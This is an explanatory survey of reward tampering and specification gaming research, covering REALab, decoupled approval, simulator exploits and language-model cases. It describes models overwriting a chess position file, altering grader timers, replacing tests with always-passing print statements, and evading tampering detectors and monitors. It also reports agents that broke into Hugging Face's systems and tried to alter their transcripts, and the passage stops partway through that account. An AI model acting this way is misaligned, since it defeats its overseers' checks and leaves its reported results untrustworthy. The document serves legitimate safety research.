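Kumar and colleagues call the pair of blocks a register. It consists of a base block and an offset block. Let *b*₀ be the base block's starting position and *b* its current position, both measured along one axis. To store a value *v*, the program puts the offset block at *b*₀ + *v*. To read the register, it subtracts *b* from the offset block's position. If neither block has moved, the result is *v*.

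If the reward is 1 and the agent pushes the offset block 5 units outwards, the reading becomes 6. At the next step the program stores a new reward, which puts the offset block back in its proper place, so the push corrupts only one reading.

If the agent moves the base block 5 units in the opposite direction instead, the error lasts. The program still measures from *b*₀ when it stores a value but from *b* when it reads one, so every later reading is

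*v* + (*b*₀ − *b*) = *v* + 5.

Storing a new reward doesn't repair this, because the program never moves the base block.

The designers included both kinds of error on purpose. Pushing the offset block represents influencing what a user reports on one occasion. Moving the base block represents permanently changing the user's preferences, as a personal assistant program might do by getting its user hooked on games that are easy to supply.

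Strictly, the reward register stores the reward function's output, so moving its blocks changes neither the function's inputs nor its rule. Kumar and colleagues treat this as equivalent to changing the rule, because the agent receives *v* + 5 at every step either way. REALab also allows input tampering. In its standard setup, another register holds the agent's score, and the reward function subtracts the previous score from the current one. If the function reads both scores from that register, moving the register's base block raises the reward only once, because the shift cancels out of every later subtraction.

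One case that Kumar and colleagues want to model resembles Mango Markets. An AI system runs a trading firm that owns many assets with no ready market, and it finds subtle ways to alter the program that calculates the firm's profit. The firm might believe it owns $1 million in assets when it could sell them for only $10. Regularly selling everything would expose the error, but would cost so much that the firm keeps trusting the calculated figure.

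### Corrupt rewards and corrupt feedback

REALab has a mathematical counterpart, which grew out of earlier work by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. The 2017 paper adds a corruption function *C*. In a state *s* with intended reward *r*, the agent observes

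*r̂* = *C*ₛ(*r*).

In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. *C* turns any reward into the maximum in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged elsewhere. The model covers badly written rules as well as tampering, because it represents only the two numbers and not the reason they differ.

No agent can do well under every possible corruption function. For any environment with intended rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror environment where each intended reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, and where the corruption function first turns it back and then applies the original corruption. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way. Yet over *t* steps its intended rewards in the two environments add up to *t*, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The paper uses this to prove that any agent's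 worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent, where regret is the intended reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy.

Assuming that only a few states are corrupt doesn't solve the problem by itself. An agent can still settle permanently in a corrupt state, even if it treats observed rewards purely as evidence about intended rewards. It learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so all its evidence about standing in the shower comes from a sensor that is broken there.

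In 2017 Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled feedback as a solution, in which the agent learns about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most *q* states are corrupt, the robot can work out the intended reward for any state that it can learn about from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* different states. With one corrupt state, asking in three different states is enough, because at least two of the answers will be correct.

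Where such information is unavailable, they suggest that the agent choose at random among all the states with high observed reward instead of going to the state with the highest. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state, then its long-run average loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kumar and colleagues extended the model from rewards to feedback of any kind, such as ratings or demonstrations. In their corrupt feedback Markov decision process, each step runs as follows:

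- In state *S*ₜ, the agent takes an action *A*ₜ and also submits a query *K*ₜ, which may be about a different action.
- The supervisor answers with the true feedback, *D*ₜ₊₁ = δ(*S*ₜ, *K*ₜ). The agent's designer chooses the feedback function δ.
- The world moves on to state *S*ₜ₊₁, and the agent receives the observed feedback, *c*(*S*ₜ₊₁, *K*ₜ, *D*ₜ₊₁), where *c* is the corruption function.

The agent's action influences the next state, *S*ₜ₊₁, and therefore how the corruption function *c* affects the feedback. Similarly, a borrower can influence the price a lender reads by trading in the pool just beforehand. Nobody has to specify *c* in REALab, because the simulated physics of the blocks determines it. A separate reward function, whose output the agent never sees, measures how well the agent did its task.

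### The Unlock Door experiment

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on Unlock Door, a REALab task. A large room contains small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small ones first.

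The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10, the value of the large apple. Each figure is the average of two training runs with different random seeds, measured over 5,000 episodes after performance had levelled off.

The agents differed in the feedback they received. A standard reinforcement learning agent got its points through a register. A secure agent got them directly, so moving the blocks could not affect what it learned. Approval agents got scores that reflected an action's long-term consequences, and they learned to choose whichever action would earn the most approval immediately. A neural network taken from the secure agent produced these scores, standing in for a human supervisor who knows the task well. The scores were not designed to discourage tampering.

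An ordinary approval agent submitted the action it was taking for approval, while a decoupled approval agent drew two actions independently from the same policy, took one, and submitted the other. Uesato and colleagues trained both kinds with two standard methods: Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and mostly picks the highest, and policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

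| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them away, ignoring the apples. Moving a block changed the agent's observed reward by far more than an apple could.

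The secure agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent rate measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from carelessness, and recommend comparing each agent with such a baseline. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched the baseline.

Without decoupling, the approval agent gathered apples until it happened to pass next to a block, then picked the block up and carried it. Because it looked only one step ahead, it never sought out blocks. Short-sighted training on approval therefore produced most of the improvement over the standard agent, and decoupling added a smaller improvement.

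For most agents the tampering rate varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, but for the standard agents it varied by 20 points across three runs. With only two runs, the difference between 78 and 84 percent therefore means little.

A second task, Seek-Avoid, showed no benefit from decoupling. The standard agent tampered in 68 percent of episodes, while every approval agent tampered in between 1 and 3 percent, whether decoupled or not. In that experiment, the approval signal itself penalized tampering. Decoupling seems to matter mainly when the supervisor overlooks tampering.

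Agents that imitate a demonstrator had a different weakness. They scored 14.0 with secure feedback, but when they received the demonstrator's actions through a register, coded as whole numbers, their returns fell to about a half or a quarter of that, depending on the method. Random movements early in an episode often shifted a register for the rest of it. A constant shift doesn't change the ranking of approved actions, but it turns the code for one action into the code for another.

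### How the agent got past the detector

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled recordings of standard agents that tampered and secure agents that didn't. The agent's penalty increased with the network's estimate of the probability of tampering, and the episode ended whenever the estimate exceeded 0.5.

In advance tests on a standard agent whose behavior it had not seen in training, the detector caught every episode that contained tampering. When the researchers attached it to the secure agent, the detector never ended an episode early, and tampering fell from 6 to 2 percent.

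The detector only delayed tampering by an agent whose reward came through the blocks. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and shift each a little at a time, rather than move one block to where it wanted it, as an ordinary tampering agent does. It tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent of all episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff.

The detector was trained to recognize tampering by agents that had been trained without a detector. Once its output became part of the reward, training favored any movement that shifted the blocks while keeping that output low.

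Uesato and colleagues suggest that a detector may be more useful for deciding whether to deploy a finished system, although an agent that learned to evade the detector during training could also pass that check. They recommend combining detection with a training method that gives undetected tampering no advantage.

### Why asking about a different action helps

Policy gradient training adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. After feedback *d* on an action *k* in state *s*, the update is

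θ ← θ + α *d* ∇ log π(*k* | *s*).

Here α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction in which moving θ makes *k* more likely. The higher the feedback, the bigger the step in that direction.

Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds an amount that depends on the state of the world but not on the query, much as a displaced base block adds 5 to every reading. If *s*′ is the state that follows the agent's action *a*, the observed feedback is

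*d* = δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s*′).

An agent that asks about its own action has *k* = *a*. Since *a* helps determine *s*′, an action that moves a block gets credit for the extra *c*(*s*′) and becomes more likely.

A decoupled agent draws *k* and *a* independently. Its average update is α times

E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*(*s*′)] · E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)].

The corruption separates into its own factor because *s*′ depends on *a*, and *a* is independent of *k*. The factor beside it is zero:

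E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] = Σₖ π(*k* | *s*) · ∇π(*k* | *s*) / π(*k* | *s*) = ∇ Σₖ π(*k* | *s*) = ∇1 = 0.

Action probabilities add up to 1, so no change in θ can make every action more likely. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering, however large the corruption.

In a small example from the paper, a desired action has an approval of 1, and a tampering action has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the feedback for that step. An agent that asks about its own action observes 1 for the desired action and 10 for tampering. Suppose instead that the agent takes each action half the time and chooses which action to ask about independently of the one it takes. The extra 10 then arrives half the time whichever action it asks about, so the average observed feedback is 6 for the desired action and 5 for tampering. Both averages are 5 higher than the true approval, which leaves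 the desired action ahead by 1. Individual updates still vary by 10 points, so learning is noisier than with clean feedback.

Q-learning needs an additional correction. When the policy favors tampering, the agent tends both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so during training, questions about tampering coincide with inflated answers even though the questions don't cause the inflation. Uesato and colleagues compensate by giving more weight to answers about actions the agent rarely asks about. They ran each version of the two-action example 100 times. With the correction, the agent favored the desired action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

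Another test used 1,000 small, randomly generated environments in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. Decoupled policy gradients earned more than 80 percent of the supervisor's own return in every environment, while the version without decoupling did so in 35 percent.

### When the corruption depends on the question

The proof fails if tampering raises the answers to some questions more than others. Uesato and colleagues point to self-aggrandizing actions, which increase the observed approval of those same actions. For example, a personal assistant might persuade its user that such persuasion is helpful.

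In the two-action case, suppose tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering, and let *p* be the probability that the agent tampers. The average feedback is then 10*p* for tampering and 1 for the desired action, so decoupling favors the desired action when *p* is below 0.1 and tampering when it is higher. This fits the researchers' conjecture that decoupling can tolerate such actions as long as they remain rare. They have not proved it in general, and they acknowledge that REALab doesn't satisfy their assumption exactly.

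If tampering replaces the feedback with one fixed number for every question, the same algebra gives an average update of zero for those steps. The agent learns nothing from them, but they don't push it toward tampering either. It stops learning entirely only if it overwrites every answer.

Attacks on price feeds usually break the assumption. The bZx attacker raised the reported price of sUSD, then deposited sUSD as collateral. If the attacker had multiplied the price of every asset by the same factor, including the borrowed asset, the size of the loan would not have changed.

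Decoupled approval is also difficult for the supervisor, who has to judge the long-term consequences of an action that the agent may never take. In the experiments, a network trained on the true rewards made these judgments over roughly 100 million steps. Human supervisors would know less about the task and could make only a tiny fraction of the judgments.

### Later tests on language models

The REALab results are now mainly of historical interest. The agents learned by trial and error to walk around a room. Those that rarely came near the blocks never discovered that moving them increased their reward, so Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between blocks and apples. They call the platform a "valid but incomplete unit test" because a method that fails there should worry its designers, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere. Since then, researchers have tested related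 ideas on language models, some of which could edit the code that scored them.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on summarizing news, simple arithmetic and classifying film reviews. Each model answered a question and then graded its own answer. When the grade served as the reward, grades for summaries exceeded the summaries' measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the reward came from an outside measure instead, the gap was about 0.55. The gap on the other two tasks was close to zero or negative.

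Separating the grade from the reward thus removed the inflation the reward had caused, but the models remained overconfident about their summaries. The experiment resembles REALab's secure agent more than its decoupled ones, because the model could not tamper with the outside measure. According to the paper, a model aware of its situation might also inflate its grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether people deploy it. A method closer to decoupled approval failed in *MONA*, where Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to pass forbidden information to a frozen model whose results determined the approval Gemini received.

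Detectors still have the weakness that appeared in REALab. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the function that tests its code. A monitor, either another language model or a probe of Qwen's internal activity, penalized any cheating it detected. Qwen still learned to cheat in most runs.

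Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. These did as well or better at equal or lower accuracy, because a model cannot learn to exploit mistakes that follow no pattern. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of its performance once a model trains against it.

Like REALab, many of these experiments deliberately let the agent tamper with its reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes another, in which a language model can rewrite its own evaluator and learns to replace the checks with print statements that always pass. The paper stresses that this access is intentional and not typical of working systems, where restricting the model's permissions would generally be simpler than changing its internal representations.

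*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward function, although they had not been trained to do that. They did so less than 1 percent of the time and under artificial conditions, but neither retraining them not to game the tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior.

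## Simulator exploits: physics bugs, fake observations and edited game states

REALab has a deliberate weak point, because it stores the reward in blocks that an agent can move. Most simulators have unplanned weak points, which researchers tend to find when a program in training scores suspiciously well. Only some exploits of these weak points are tampering, though people often call them all cheating. A simulator keeps the simulated facts, the observations and the score as variables in the same computer's memory, and whether an exploit is tampering depends on which of these the agent changed.

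| What the agent changed | Readings | Examples | Nearest attack in decentralized finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the simulated world, through a flaw in its physics | Accurate | A swimmer that gains speed from calculation errors | None on a price feed |
| The observation | False | A robot hand that only appears to hold an object; a bucket that makes dry tomatoes look watered | bZx on 18 February 2020; Mango Markets |
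| Stored state, reference data or test code | False or bypassed | A deleted answer file; an overwritten chess position; a rewritten test | Bonzo Lend and Ostium; none for test code |

### Physics bugs

The famous physics bugs are old, and some date from the 1990s. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs by copying them with random changes and keeping the ones that do best on a fitness function, which plays the same role as a reward function. The 32 stories were chosen from 90 submissions, so they show what can happen but not how often.

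In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Some of the swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at impossible speeds. The simulator used Euler's method, which divides motion into short steps and treats speed and acceleration as constant during each one. A part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring shows what goes wrong. Let *x* be its position, *v* its speed and −ω²*x* its acceleration, where a larger ω means a faster swing. A step of length *h* gives

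*x*′ = *x* + *hv* and *v*′ = *v* − *h*ω²*x*.

The energy of the swing is proportional to *v*² + ω²*x*², and substituting the new values gives

*v*′² + ω²*x*′² = (1 + *h*²ω²)(*v*² + ω²*x*²).

In reality the energy would stay the same, but in the simulation it grows at every step. A slow swing with *h*ω = 0.01 gains about 1 percent over 100 steps. A fast one with *h*ω = 0.5 gains 25 percent in a single step. Sims's simulator was more complicated, but errors also built up in fast motion, so breeding for good swimmers favored twitching.

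Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with simulated soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator then pushed them back out, using none of their energy, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate quickly across the ground.

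Reinforcement learning also finds such flaws. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes two teams trained to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Seekers received +1 if any hider was in their line of sight and −1 if none was, and hiders received the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them in place, which the researchers expected to end the contest.

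After 380 million games, the seekers found another way into the shelter. They brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode it to the shelter. This worked because agents could move themselves without touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. Baker and colleagues report these stages as averages over three training runs and don't give a rate per game.

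The readings in these cases were accurate. The twitching swimmers did cross the simulated water quickly, and the seekers on their boxes could see the hiders. In the causal diagrams, the agent's influence ran along *A* → *S* → *O* → *R*, the same path as when an agent does the task as intended. A better sensor would therefore not have helped, and Sims had to repair the simulator.

No attack on a price feed fits this description, because the feed would have to be working properly. In the nearest case, the first bZx attack on 15 February 2020, the trader exploited the contracts' failure to invoke a safety check properly and needed no false valuation of collateral. A closer match would be a bug that let a borrower create genuine tokens from nothing and deposit them. The lender would then have the right price and the right number of tokens, but would still lose money.

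As with Mango Markets, whether a reading is accurate depends on what it stands for. If Sims had wanted to design a real swimming robot, the simulated speed would have been an estimate of the robot's speed in real water, and the twitching would have made that estimate badly wrong.

Sometimes a reading is false even within the simulation. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The fitness function rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large to store and rolled over to zero, as a counter with a maximum of 65,535 returns to 0 when it goes one higher. This is input tampering because the reading was zero while the braking force was enormous, even though random changes and selection produced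 it, as they did the twitching.

### Fake observations

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built a system that learned its reward function from people (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017). A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that came closer to the desired behavior. The system fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the agent on it. The agent learned to do a simulated backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

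A robot trained with the same method to pick up objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. This could happen without any plan to deceive. If the hand happens to pass in front of the object in one clip, an evaluator may mistake that for a grasp and prefer the clip. The fitted reward function then favors the pose, and training makes it more common in later clips.

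OpenAI doesn't report how often this happened. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

The person received a false reading, and their choices then trained the reward function, so the case combines input tampering with reward function tampering. The most similar price attack is the bZx attack of 18 February, where checking the rest of the market would have exposed the false price. Likewise, a second camera at the robot's side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

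*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a tomato-watering environment in which an agent can falsify its own observations. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each watered tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward function counts the tomatoes that look watered in the agent's observation. While the agent stands on a particular tile with a bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered, although the plants haven't changed. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

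It is easy to estimate how much the bucket is worth. Suppose an agent waters each tomato once every *m* steps. The probability that a tomato is still wet *k* steps after watering is 0.97ᵏ, so the average share of wet tomatoes is

(1 − 0.97ᵐ) / (0.03*m*).

For a round of 20 steps, this is 76 percent. The bucket shows 100 percent and requires no further walking. In a smaller garden where a round took only 5 steps, honest work would yield 94 percent, and the agent would have much less to gain from the bucket.

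Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to alter their observations instead of watering the tomatoes. The researchers published only average scores over the best 15 of 20 runs, which don't show how many individual runs ended with the program in the bucket. The results are also dated, because both programs learned from scratch by trial and error.

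The researchers ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every tomato automatically. The two are easy to tell apart in a causal diagram because a sprinkler changes the state of the garden, *S*, while the bucket changes Θᴼ, the relation between the garden and the reading. But both would give the agent the same view of the tomatoes and the same reward, so an agent that learns only from these can't distinguish them.

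Of the price attacks, the one on Mango Markets most resembles the bucket. Eisenberg distorted every price the feed used, and the bucket likewise falsifies the reading of every tomato at once. The main difference is that Eisenberg had to pay to raise a real market price, while the agent only has to walk a short distance to the bucket, which has no effect on the plants.

### Deleted answers, edited positions and altered timers

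An agent that can reach the right files can edit the data behind the score instead of staging a scene for a camera. In one of the older cases that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers were evolving repairs for faulty software. The fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files, and gave higher scores for smaller differences. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores even though they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave it and all the others full marks.

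Another repair experiment in the collection resulted in specification gaming. A system called GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list. The tests read the list correctly, but their rule was faulty because it counted an empty list as sorted.

Deleting the answers resembles the attack on Bonzo Lend, where the software also treated missing data as success. Both errors benefited others besides whoever triggered them.

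In an experiment that breeds programs, a program leaves more copies only by outscoring its rivals, so deleting the answers gives it no advantage if its rivals' scores also become perfect. Selection then stops working, much as decoupled feedback stops teaching the agent anything when tampering replaces every answer with the same number.

Language models have edited game states after inspecting the software around them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists a chess experiment from *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) among the publicized examples. The researchers told a model to win against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, and gave it command-line access to the computer running the game. A text file held the current position. In some games, OpenAI's o1-preview overwrote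 this file with a position in which Stockfish was losing badly, and Stockfish resigned. The model tried to cheat in about 37 percent of its games and won by cheating in about 6 percent. These figures include other tricks, so the rate for overwriting the position alone was presumably lower. The model was not being trained, so the outcome of the game stood in for a reward.

The file was supposed to record the result of the moves that both sides had made, and after o1-preview's edit it no longer did. The edit therefore falsified a record, although one could argue that it changed a fact and not a reading, because the file was the only board. A tic-tac-toe program from 1997, also in Lehman and colleagues' collection, was specification gaming, because it won through real forfeits and falsified no record. It played on an infinitely large board and requested moves extremely far away. Its opponents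 enlarged their stored boards to include those moves, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

Models can also tamper with timers. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that recent models modified tests or scoring code and found the answers used to check their work, although METR had designed its tasks to resist cheating. In one task, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that does heavy computation on a graphics chip. METR counted reward hacking in 6 of 24 runs, or 25 percent. This figure includes both runs that overwrote the grader's timer and runs that copied the grader's answer, so it is an upper limit on how often o3 altered the timer.

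The Ostium attack is the closest match for the chess position and the timer. The attacker used access to the company's systems to send false prices through a channel that the contracts trusted. A blockchain is better protected than the chess game in one respect: nobody may rewrite its record, so an attacker has to supply false data before it is recorded. An agent may also try to tamper with the record of its own conduct, as agents tried to do in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

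### Models that rewrite their tests

An agent that can edit its tests can change the scoring rule without altering the readings. In another METR task, software scored programs written in Rust. The model replaced the evaluator with a few lines of code that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program for every problem and scored 100 percent.

*From Rebound to Remedy* followed such behavior through training. Two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, worked on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing all the tests. Both models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although nobody prompted them to. Training went through three phases:

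- For about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little. Their new tests still contained real checks, which their own solutions failed.
- From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly and rarely succeeded.
- After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail. This soon became their main strategy.

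The pattern appeared in both models across five training runs with different random seeds. Its final phase, the return to rewriting tests, depended on how much reward the models could get honestly. When the researchers switched to easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests, but Llama solved fewer and did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, both models went back sooner. This fits Ring and Orseau's formula for the delusion box, in which an agent that can get less reward honestly needs less confidence that the box exists before using it.

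The language models in Denison and colleagues' 2024 experiment, now history, rewrote their reward function far less often.

No attack on a price feed is equivalent to rewriting a test, because a feed supplies readings and doesn't control the rule applied to them. The closest equivalent in decentralized finance is gathering enough votes to change a contract's formula.

Training for reasoning seems to make models generally more inclined to exploit their tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested models in eight environments and compared four pairs of open-source models with and without reasoning training. The training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 percent. Countermeasures common at the time did not eliminate it.

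### Why a gap between scores does not prove intent

An overwritten chess file is direct evidence of what a model did, but often the only evidence is that the observed score is higher than it should be. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the 2017 gridworlds to text and had four language models from 2025 play them without further training. The table gives the models' average scores for tomato watering and the difference between the observed and hidden scores.

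| Model | Observed score | Hidden score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

The two scores can differ only while the agent is in the bucket, so the gap depends on how long it stayed there and how many tomatoes were dry. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the maximum observed score at about 55. If that estimate refers to the original 100-step episodes, the agent's observed score rises by about 0.55 per step in the bucket, and GPT-5-mini spent very roughly 20 of its 50 steps there. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had identical observed and hidden scores for every random seed, which suggests it never entered the bucket.

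Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps of the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel, but the gaps are also consistent with a model that did not understand the task. The prompt showed the grid, identified the letter A as the agent, and listed four possible moves. It did not mention a goal, a reward or the effect of the bucket. Later prompts added the model's recent observations and actions but still no rewards. The researchers left this information out so that the models would not recognize the published gridworlds and imitate safe behavior.

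A model in this position might walk to the bucket because it is an unusual symbol on the grid, and then stay there because it has no reason to leave. In the same study, Qwen3-235B-Thinking made a similar mistake in a gridworld about accepting shutdown. It earned a high hidden score of 41.27, as though it had respected the off switch, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. After being shut down there, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

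A result with no gap is equally hard to interpret. Qwen3-235B-Instruct may have stayed out of the bucket because it was watering tomatoes, or it may never have moved toward it. Its hidden score of 5.01 was the best of the four but only about a third of the estimated maximum of 15.

Looking only for an observed score above the hidden one can miss an exploit. In Boat Race, another of the gridworlds, an agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles clockwise and is supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini's published reasoning and movements show it stepping back and forth over one arrow, which is specification gaming. Yet its average hidden score, 12.66, was higher than its observed score of 9.43, because the two scores measure different things on different scales.

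Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the missing instructions explained the failures. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking still did better, scoring 48.42 without being told the goal, and they conclude that unclear instructions are not the main problem. But they tested only one model in one gridworld, and that model had no gap in tomato watering, so the result doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini went to the bucket.

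Comparing a model with itself before and after training gives better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models on Boat Race with the observed reward. Before training, the models had poor observed and hidden scores. Afterwards, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions scored about 22 on the observed measure and near zero on the hidden one, and they moved back and forth over a single arrow. Training on the observed reward clearly caused that behavior, but this doesn't show that the models intended it.

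Charles Ofria once wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates eventually rose anyway. The organisms had evolved not to reproduce when they received the test's particular inputs, so the test missed the fast ones. When Ofria made the test inputs match the normal environment, some organisms began randomly performing or skipping the tasks that sped up their reproduction. One that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing. Copying, random mutation and the removal of whatever the test caught produced this behavior, even though it looks like calculated deceit.

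Coding experiments face the same problem of interpretation. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained agents with a lenient grader and checked them with a strict one. A program could fool the lenient grader in three known ways. It could end the test run early with a signal of success, change the reports so that failed tests appeared as passes, or return an object that claims to be equal to anything. (The last trick works much like Bonzo's signature of zeros.)

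A program that passes the lenient grader but fails the strict one corresponds to a gap between observed and hidden scores. Hu and colleagues confirm a hack only if one of the three tricks also appears in the code, because the strict grader may reject a program for an unrelated reason. The equivalent for tomato watering would be a record of each model's movements, which would show what the model did but not why.

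Models' stated reasons are also unreliable. The written reasoning hid or disguised the trick in about 30 percent of the confirmed hacks by two Qwen models and in nearly all of those by Llama and Gemma models. In a related test, one model could identify the tricks as reward hacking but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

An agent can also adopt a trick without ever being rewarded for it. Hu and colleagues gave other models ten programs from a trained agent as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced confirmed hacks in 85 percent of its own programs, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1 percent. The researchers suggest that the trick may have spread partly because it looked like ordinary test software.

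*From Rebound to Remedy* compared the models' internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they involved taking a shortcut, and did the same for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. On the shortcut measure, attempts that rewrote tests scored higher than attempts that didn't in about 97 percent of comparisons. The deception measure tracked test rewriting less consistently. The paper takes this as a sign that the models were taking an opportunity more than trying to mislead anyone. The result is suggestive, but it depends on whether sentences about everyday deception capture what deception would look like in a program.

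To test the tomato result more rigorously, researchers could tell the models what the task is and what the bucket does, then compare how often they visit the bucket's tile in two versions of the gridworld, one where the bucket works and one where the tile has no effect. Separating tampering from clumsiness in REALab required a similar comparison. If the models visited the tile equally often in both versions, the fake view would not be what attracted them. If they visited it more often when the bucket worked, that would show that the bucket's effect influenced their choice, though researchers would need further work to tell whether the models wanted reward itself or had misunderstood what the gardener wanted.

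## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: agents that tried to alter the record

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents could already produce the answers the benchmark required, but they expected a scorer to read the transcripts of their work and reject any answer they had not earned. They spent days looking for ways to alter those transcripts. OpenAI was not running such a scorer, so a correct answer would have passed by itself, and altering a transcript could not have raised any agent's score.

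Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. OpenAI's own technical report covers events from May onward and includes more about security and training.

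### A flag and a judge

The benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks built from real software flaws. The agent receives a known flaw in a program and has to turn it into a working attack (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026, *ExploitGym*). The target holds a secret value, called a flag, that the agent should be able to read only by breaking in. The agent submits the flag as proof that the attack worked.

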